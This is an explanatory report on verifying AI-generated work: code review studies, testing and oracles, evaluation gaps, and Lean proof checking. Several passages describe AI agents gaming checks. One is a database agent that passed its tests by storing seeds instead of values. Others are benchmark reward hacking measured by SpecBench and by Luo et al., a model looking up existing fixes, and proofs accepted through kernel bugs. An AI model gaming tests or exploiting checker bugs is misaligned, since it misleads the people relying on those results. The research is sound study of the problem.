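Opening a fresh session made no significant difference by itself in Song's experiment. That may be because the errors were planted, so Opus's earlier conversation contained no argument for them. The records are also imperfect. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so those findings may not have been the model's unedited output.

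*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested review on real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for the same 116 competitive programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other model's, and submitted a final version without running any code. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Fixed | Broken | Correct after review |
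|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so self-review can catch a lot. Opus had only ten failures, and its self-review fixed three but introduced three new ones. Having GPT-5.5 review Opus's work made the results worse. In both cases the stronger model was the better reviewer, and its strength mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that did the work.

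The experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's gain came from finding faults. The reviewer had to submit a complete program, so it could have solved the problem again instead. Comparing its results with a second attempt by a model that had never seen the first would separate the effect of reviewing from the effect of trying again.

### Preferring its own output

A reviewing system may also have to choose between its own draft and another's. According to Ghanem, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own output.

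The harm from such a bias depends on how good the rival work is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own daily work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standards as its staff. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported results for six recent models in November. None met the standard for employees, so a model that favoured its own draft over an employee's would often be choosing the weaker one.

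A model could favor its own work without anything like vanity. If it leaves an important finding out of its report, it presumably did not rate that finding highly, and it will apply the same priorities when it compares the report with one that includes the finding. Asking it to choose again won't help if its priorities stay the same. This bias is harder to detect than a bug when nobody can run or measure the work, as with a research plan, because no test fails.

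### Where self-review works

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that earlier findings of models failing to correct themselves apply to specific models, prompts and tasks, and don't show a universal inability. Self-review suits some tasks well, particularly those where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Boolean satisfiability is a standard example. The task is to set each variable to true or false so as to satisfy every clause in a list, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". Finding a solution to a long list can require an enormous search, but checking one requires only a pass through the clauses. The question contains everything needed for the check, so the information argument does not rule it out.

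Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models such problems, then asked each to review its answer without tools or hints. This removed about 66% of the errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 79% correct to 93%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. The review changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

The results were worse on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess several words. The same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so its review did not distinguish good clues from bad ones, and its score fell.

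Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to different kinds of reasoning question. Self-correction tended to help more on the kinds rated easier to check. The ratings are model judgements, but the trend fits the satisfiability results.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception in *Coding Triangle*. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, judged its own programs more accurately on the hardest problems than on medium-difficulty ones. But it got most of the hardest problems wrong, so a judge that rejected every program would also look accurate on them. A reviewer's accuracy therefore means little unless we also know how much good work it rejects.

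### Reviewers that reject good work

Rejecting correct work can be a larger problem than missing faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs, with simulations confirming which were correct. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model.

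Suppose a reviewer misses 3.5% of faulty designs and rejects 59% of correct ones. If 10 designs out of 100 are faulty, it will reject about 10 faulty designs and 53 correct ones, so roughly 85% of its rejections will be wrong. If it rejected only 2% of correct designs, it would reject about 10 faulty designs and 2 correct ones. In the first case, an agent that acts on every rejection would spend most of its time rewriting designs that already worked, and each rewrite could introduce a new fault.

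*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models frequently reject code that meets its requirements, and that asking a model to explain its decision and propose a fix can make it more likely to criticise correct code. A model asked to list problems is likely to list some even if there are none.

The reviewers in Mahmud's experiment did not produce the faulty designs, so their low miss rates correspond to P(miss) in the coincident-failure ratio, not to the miss rate on a model's own mistakes. At a ratio of 3, a miss rate of 3.5% would become 10.5% on a model's own mistakes, which many teams could accept. A capable reviewer can therefore be useful even when its errors overlap with the producer's.

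### Training a model to check

Developers can also train models specifically to check work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, took three small models and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another copy to judge whether its own solutions were correct. They then tested how well each copy judged solutions by a different model:

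| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems barely improved their judgement or made it worse, while training them to judge improved it substantially. Chen and colleagues conclude that solving and checking are separate skills, and that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to check them. The largest model fits this conclusion less well, since training it to solve problems improved its judgement almost as much as training it to judge. Whether the two skills stay separate in models many times larger is an open question.

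Learning to judge also made the models about as good at solving problems as direct training did, and their solutions were shorter. So self-review can improve, and the improvement can carry over to the work itself. But the training relied on a program to identify the right solutions by comparing each answer with a reference solution that the model had not written.

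## What does running and testing a program show?

Running a program can expose faults that its author and a reviewer both missed, but only if those faults affect that run. Code usually goes through several checks before it is used, and each lets through errors that a later one may catch.

### From text to a tested program

Suppose the greenhouse sensor must flag any reading outside the range from −10 to 40 °C, and the specification adds that both ends count as inside. An agent writes this function in C, a common language for small devices:

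```c
bool in_range(double t) {
    return t >= -10.0 && t < 40.0;
}
```

The function returns true if the temperature t is at least −10 and less than 40. The second comparison should be "at most 40", so the function is wrong at exactly 40 °C and right at every other temperature.

The compiler first parses the program, splitting its text into statements and expressions according to the language's grammar. Parsing fails if a required semicolon is missing, but it doesn't detect a wrong comparison, such as "less than" where the programmer meant "at most", because both are grammatical.

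Type checking checks whether each value is the right kind for the place where the program uses it. It would reject `in_range("warm")`, which supplies text where the function requires a number. It accepts the faulty comparison because both sides are numbers, and it would usually accept a reading in Fahrenheit for the same reason.

Once the compiler has translated the program, a linker connects it to any libraries it uses. The build should fail if one of those libraries doesn't exist. This is a useful check on generated code because agents routinely call on software packages that don't exist, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out. However, attackers register the invented names in advance, so a build that should have failed can bring in the attacker's code instead.

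A program that compiles may still crash or never finish, which only a run can reveal. Running `in_range(20)` returns true, so the function works for 20 °C on this machine. A test suite repeats this for a list of inputs and compares each result with an expected one:

| Input | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | true | true | Pass |
| 55 | false | false | Pass |
| 40 | true | false | Fail |

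With only the first two tests, the agent could truthfully report that every test passed and that the tests ran every line of the function. The third test exposes the error because it tries the boundary.

A test suite can sometimes cover every possible input. If the sensor reports temperatures from −40 to 125 °C in steps of 0.1, there are only 1,651 possible readings, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so testing can establish that it adds correctly in every case, though not how fast it runs or how much heat it tolerates. Two 64-bit numbers have more than 10³⁸ possible pairs, too many for any computer to try.

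When there are too many inputs to test them all, a program can generate some at random. A thousand random draws from the sensor's 1,651 readings would include 40.0 only about 45% of the time, which is why many generators favour boundaries, zeros and empty values. Random inputs are good at finding crashes, which are easy to recognise. Wrong answers are harder to spot because nobody has written down the right answer for each random input. A test can still catch some of them by checking a general rule, such as that a sorted list must contain the same items as the original.

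A developer who has rewritten a program to make it faster can also check the results against a trusted older version by running both on the same inputs and looking for differences. Krentsel and colleagues note that agreement covers only the inputs tested. If no test stores a 4-megabyte value in a database, a fault that affects such values will go unnoticed. The older version may also be wrong. If the sensor's previous software also used "less than 40", the versions will agree at 40 °C and the comparison will miss the bug. If the new version corrects the bug, the versions will differ, and someone will have to work out which is right.

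### Who decides what the right output is?

Software engineers call a way of telling right outputs from wrong ones a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. The sensor's third test has an oracle only because the specification defines both ends of the range as inside it. Without that definition, the function would still return false at 40 °C, but nobody could tell whether that was a mistake until a person decided what it should return.

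Models that write tests also get the expected output wrong more often than the input. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to write tests from descriptions of functions in seven public problem sets, then examined each faulty test by hand. On six of the sets, between 80% and 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. On the seventh, none had a bad input.

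Those figures are shares of the faulty tests only. When the researchers supplied the inputs, the same model gave the right expected output for 72% of them on one standard set of problems and 53% on a harder version. Current models would presumably do better, but expected outputs are harder to get right than inputs for any model, because almost any valid input makes a usable test, while an expected output has to match what the function should do.

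Huang and colleagues tried to improve the expected outputs of tests by running code. Their system has a model write a candidate program from the description, runs the proposed tests against it, and revises the tests that fail. With GPT-4.1-mini, this gave correct expected outputs for 58% of tests on a difficult set, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. They call the candidate program a source of truth independent of the documentation, but this overstates its independence, because the model wrote the program from that documentation. Running the program can expose an arithmetic mistake, but not a misreading that the test and the program share.

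### The database that stopped storing data

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts a case that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described at a conference in 2026. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data.

Stoica's group gives the details in a May paper, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The group built a set of agents that design, write and test key-value stores, which are databases that store each value under a key and return it on request. The main rule for correctness was that reading a key must return the last value written under it.

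After about twelve rounds without progress, the number of operations per second jumped about sixfold. The benchmark calculated each test value from its key and a small starting number called a seed. The agent took advantage of this by writing a program that stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value at every read. It returned the correct bytes each time and passed the correctness checks. The gain came from saving memory. The paper's standard workload has 250 million values of 100 bytes, which would take up 25 gigabytes, while the same number of seeds takes up 4 gigabytes.

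The benchmark recorded the speed and the returned bytes accurately, and the agent didn't need to tamper with either. A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found the fault. A 20% gain might not have prompted anyone to look. Liu and colleagues recommend using test values with hidden randomness that the program can't recalculate, and restarting the database during tests to see whether the data survive.

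Another shortcut from the same project could be a cheat or a good design, depending on the customer's data. Databases usually apply a scrambling function to each key to decide where to store its value. In one set of test data, the keys were whole numbers with few gaps, so the agent skipped this step and used the numbers directly. With names or widely spaced numbers as keys, the database would have silently returned wrong answers. But Liu and colleagues accept that for a customer whose keys really are closely packed whole numbers, this would be a legitimate optimisation, and the specification should then mention it.

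### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel and colleagues, who include Stoica, use the database case to separate two reasons why a program can pass its tests and still fail its users. They write a successful test as:

E(P, R, M) = pass

P is the program, E is the evaluator, such as a test suite, and R is the written requirements. M is the set of conditions that the test assumes, called the environment model (not an AI model). The users care about I, which is what they actually want, and W, the real world in which the program will run. The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I, and the *model gap* is the difference between M and W.

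The database had both gaps, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. Nobody had written down that it must keep whatever values its users supply, because any engineer would take that for granted. The test values were also predictable, unlike the values real users would store.

Krentsel and colleagues also define an *evaluation gap*, in which a program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the evaluator accepts it anyway. The sensor's function can illustrate all three:

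- If the suite lacks the test at 40 °C, the bug passes through an evaluation gap.
- If the specification doesn't say whether 40 °C counts as inside, that is a requirement gap.
- If an unplugged probe reports 0 °C and nobody foresaw this, the function will treat a broken sensor as healthy because of a model gap.

For fixed requirements and conditions, a team can in principle close the evaluation gap by trying every input or by formal proof. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed. People often recognise bad behaviour when they see it but can't state the rule in advance. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure one. A fuller description of the world wouldn't settle the model gap, because it would be another model that somebody would have to check for omissions.

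These arguments rule out certainty, but they don't show that the gaps are large. Krentsel and colleagues agree that, for the 8-bit adder, one can close both gaps with respect to correct addition. The framework also sorts failures better than it predicts them, since almost any failure fits under one of its two headings once it has happened.

Sorting is still useful because the remedies differ. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that people approve the requirements and that evidence from the running system correct the assumptions about its environment. Sometimes a test run alone reveals a missing requirement. Liu and colleagues specified a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and the agent built a database that used all 8 while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. They had assumed any sensible design would leave some memory free. Once they added this requirement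 to the specification, the agent left about 15% free.

### Tests and maintainers

Open-source projects show how often an experienced person finds fault with code that passes its tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real issues from such projects and counts an AI-written change, or patch, as correct if it passes selected tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Pradel and Liu, who found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests, so more thorough testing would have caught them.

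Human reviewers reject many AI-written patches that pass the tests. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the approval rate for each model's patches by 0.68. An approval rate of 34%, for example, counted as 50%.

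The maintainers' reasons included failure to fix the issue, damage to other code and poor code quality. Patches with either of the first two faults clearly should not have passed the tests. But the tests never covered style, so they were not wrong to pass a working patch that ignored the project's style. Half is therefore too high an estimate of how often the tests were wrong about whether the code worked. The models also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, and METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

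Newer benchmarks try to measure what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one in which more than 20 maintainers defined what would be acceptable in their own projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. At the launch in June 2026, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reported that the most capable models still did poorly on the benchmark and that it produced 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

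Reviewers seem to know that passing the automated checks isn't enough. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would likely accept a human contributor's new tests without further explanation once the checks had passed, compared with 61.5% for AI-written tests. The survey measured trust rather than the quality of the tests, and prejudice may explain some of the difference.

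### Passes without the work

An agent may also pass the tests without doing the task they are meant to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For example, the visible tests for a database might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test might do both in one query.

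The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, which reflects the worse cases, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on some tasks above 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

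Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score at the expense of the task. They found deliberate exploits, but a program without exploits can also have bugs that appear only when features interact. The gap is better read as how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whatever the cause.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used a stricter definition. They examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited a weakness that affected its score. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose steeply and then fell:

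| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The fall does not prove that the newer models are more honest, because the test settings differed and may have given them fewer opportunities to exploit tasks. They also passed fewer tasks, and a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, which removes the task from the calculation. For Anthropic's models, this accounts for only about 7 points of the drop. The rates depend heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, none of the models compared exceeded 13%.

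AI judges classified the runs. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 39. They agreed with each other on 31 runs, and the AI judges gave the same label in all 31. The researchers disagreed on the other eight, which shows that the category is not sharply defined.

A model can pass a coding test undeservedly and still produce good code. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which found that 63% of one model's successful SWE-Bench Pro solutions came from looking up the existing fix. A company that wants its bug repaired may be happy with a fix found this way. The pass is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that the model could have repaired a bug nobody had fixed before.

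### Good code that fails

Tests can also reject work that meets the specification. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that estimated about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. In other tasks, the instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. A programmer could follow such instructions exactly and still fail. Developers on real projects had written the tests to check one particular change, not every valid way to make it.

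Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. An agent-assisted review put this group at 4.1% of the benchmark, and human engineers put it at 9.4%. The best models were passing 80.3% of all the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that a model passed. Weak tests could explain many of those passes. In the rest, the model may have guessed the missing details or found them somewhere. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

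Tests seem to reject valid patches less often on SWE-bench Verified, where people had screened out many unfair tests. METR had maintainers review a few failed patches covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19%.

A *flaky* test fails on some runs and passes on others even though the code hasn't changed. Suppose a test gives the sensor's software two seconds to resume after a simulated power cut. On a busy machine the software may need three, and the test will then fail. Rare failures add up in a large suite. If each of 500 tests wrongly fails once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, then in 39% of runs a correct program will fail at least one test.

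Developers usually rerun a failed test and, if it passes, blame the test. But some real bugs are also intermittent. If the software itself fails to resume after one power cut in ten, a rerun will pass 90% of the time, and the developer will then dismiss a fault that greenhouse owners will eventually encounter.

### When the compiler itself is in doubt

A compiler can itself be compromised, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984. Compilers are programs, and developers normally use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson described a compiler altered to detect the system's login program and add a secret password to it. A second alteration made it detect its own source code and add both changes to any new compiler it produced. He could then delete both changes from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would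 get another altered compiler, and reading the source would not reveal the changes. Krentsel and colleagues conclude from this that inspection alone can't establish trust in code that somebody else created.

Testing provides some protection, because a test runs the compiled program and so checks the compiler's work as well as the programmer's. If the compiler mistranslated the comparison in `in_range`, the test at 40 °C could expose the error. But testing would miss a secret password, because no tester would think to type it.

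The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a way to look for such tampering. A second, unrelated compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program translates the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with and the process is repeatable, the final result should match it bit for bit. The comparison can miss the tampering only if the second compiler contains it too.

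Ordinary compiler bugs are more common than sabotage. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs by running randomly generated C programs through several compilers and comparing the results. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. Such bugs usually appear only with unusual combinations of instructions, so when a new program misbehaves, the fault is far more likely to be in the program than in the compiler.

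An agent that writes a temperature check cannot influence the compiler unless it can change the compiler's files or settings. A team can remove most of that risk by rebuilding the finished program and rerunning its tests on a machine the agent has never had access to.

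## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

Some results come with evidence that anyone can check on their own computer, without trusting the person or system that produced them. For example, one can factor 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers by dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, gives 83 × 97. Anyone can then check that answer with one multiplication.

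### Hard to find, easy to check

The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA-896 is a 270-digit (896-bit) number from a set of public challenges that test how hard factoring is. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number's two 135-digit factors, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the processors were otherwise idle.

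Checking the factors by long multiplication takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in an instant. A pocket calculator is enough for a partial check. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. This partial check could miss an error in the middle digits that the full multiplication would catch.

The previous record was 16 days old. Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored an 862-bit number. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* still listed 896 bits as the public record on 1 December. The site attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics, and estimates that the 2,048-bit numbers in common use are tens of billions of times harder to factor.

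Multiplying the factors shows that they are right, but not how Weis got them. The product would be the same if someone had secretly kept the factors when the number was created, so the account of Claude's part needs other evidence. The check also depends on stating the task properly. Without the words "greater than 1", the answer "1 × RSA-896" would pass.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so checking examples cannot confirm them. A proof can, but a reader has to be sure of every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a *formal proof*, a computer usually checks each step down to the basic rules of logic. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a *proof assistant*. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians.

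A three-line example shows the main parts:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k
theorem six_even : IsEven 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
#print axioms six_even
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there is some whole number k for which n = k + k. The second line states the theorem that 6 is even and gives its proof, called the *proof term*, after the `:=` sign. The proof term consists of 3, which is the value of k, and `rfl`, the rule that everything equals itself. The third line lists any *axioms*, statements accepted without proof, that the theorem depends on, and here there are none.

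A small program, the *kernel*, checks the proof term. It replaces `IsEven 6` with its definition, substitutes 3 for k, calculates 3 + 3 and confirms that the result is 6. If the term contained 4 instead of 3, the kernel would reject it.

Proof terms can also cover infinitely many cases. If two even numbers are a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), which is also even. One can write this proof as a function that takes k and m and adds them. The kernel checks the reasoning once for all values of k and m, whereas a test would try only particular numbers.

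The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof. De Moura (2026) stresses in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the part of Lean that turns a user's text into proof terms is untrusted by design. The kernel gives any reasoner with limited time an outside check on a proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s. The function's zeros, the values of s at which it equals 0, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of one half, except the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

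Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take more than eleven years. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems.

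Dozens of people had compiled the proof without errors. Volunteers also exported it as plain data, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere, and ran several independently written kernels on the export. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one kernel, nanoda, accepted the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

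Some runs stopped without a verdict, but this wasn't evidence against the proof. An older copy of con-leche couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one of the structures in it; the newer copy accepted it. A third kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, and those five passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks at the University of Waterloo confirmed the original proof on 21 November. Four days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted, after five hours. Both versions also prove the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The communities' certificate doesn't cover that result.

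Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. The agent only started programs whose results it did not determine, and the published scripts and files let others repeat the runs. Using a related model would have been a serious weakness if the agent had judged the proof by reading it.

### What people still had to confirm

A kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short enough to read in full. It makes a claim about every complex number s:

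| Condition or conclusion in Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | If s is a zero of the zeta function, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is one half. |

The third condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1. A function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there, and the condition ensures that this choice can't affect the theorem.

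A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. Experts had reviewed the definition and the theorem's statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The communities put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, then used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

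The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were part of the release, so they had no such history. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. Two of them require the real part of s to be greater than 0. If they also allowed it to equal 0, they would include zeros whose real part is 0, and the theorem would be false.

People also had to confirm that the proof used no extra axioms. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rubinstein and Sutherland found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One is that two statements that imply each other are equal. Mathematicians use these axioms routinely, and none is specific to prime numbers.

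Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but the proof does not yet come with a full explanation that people can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. Alpöge describes the argument as incredibly long and intends to work on understanding and explaining it.

### When the statement is wrong

A small slip in stating a theorem can change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an invented example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. In the original theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version in the post leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

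Lean would accept that statement as grammatical, but no valid proof of it could exist, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If `IsEven` were defined with `n = k` instead of `n = k + k`, every number would count as even, and the kernel would accept a proof that 7 is even. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built three small files with similarly misleading definitions. The files passed every automated check, and only reading the definitions revealed the problems.

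In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader could easily assume that it did.

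Reading the statement is harder when it depends on many definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and in mid-November Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. The author considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. It is evidence that they don't wrongly leave out a group, since the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false. But the theorem could still be provable if a definition wrongly let in extra groups.

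A formal proof may not follow the written one, even when it proves the right statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up doesn't correspond to the written argument. They also proved that no algorithm can faithfully translate mathematical prose in every case, though this doesn't show how often translations fail in practice. If the formal statement is correct, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is valid.

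### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, but the disproof was wrong. De Moura explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same trick could have been used to "prove" any theorem.

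Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. The bug in nanoda was different, and its developer had already fixed it, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the error. Two unrelated bugs are unlikely to let the same honest mistake through, but an agent that searches for a proof both checkers will accept can end up using both bugs. Kumar couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

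On 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI to search Lean's kernel for bugs and had found several more, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

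Con-leche was part of the response to these bugs. Claude wrote this kernel under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Bugs in the compiler or the software that runs the kernel could still cause errors, so there is also a version in Rust (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Since Claude helped produce both con-leche and the Riemann proof, the agreement of nanoda and the official kernel is valuable additional evidence.

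A fault outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof appear to pass. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in Lean's text handling to make Lean display a short, nonsensical proof as checked. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Successful compilation was therefore weaker evidence than the results from separate kernels that checked the exported proof.

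### Proofs about software

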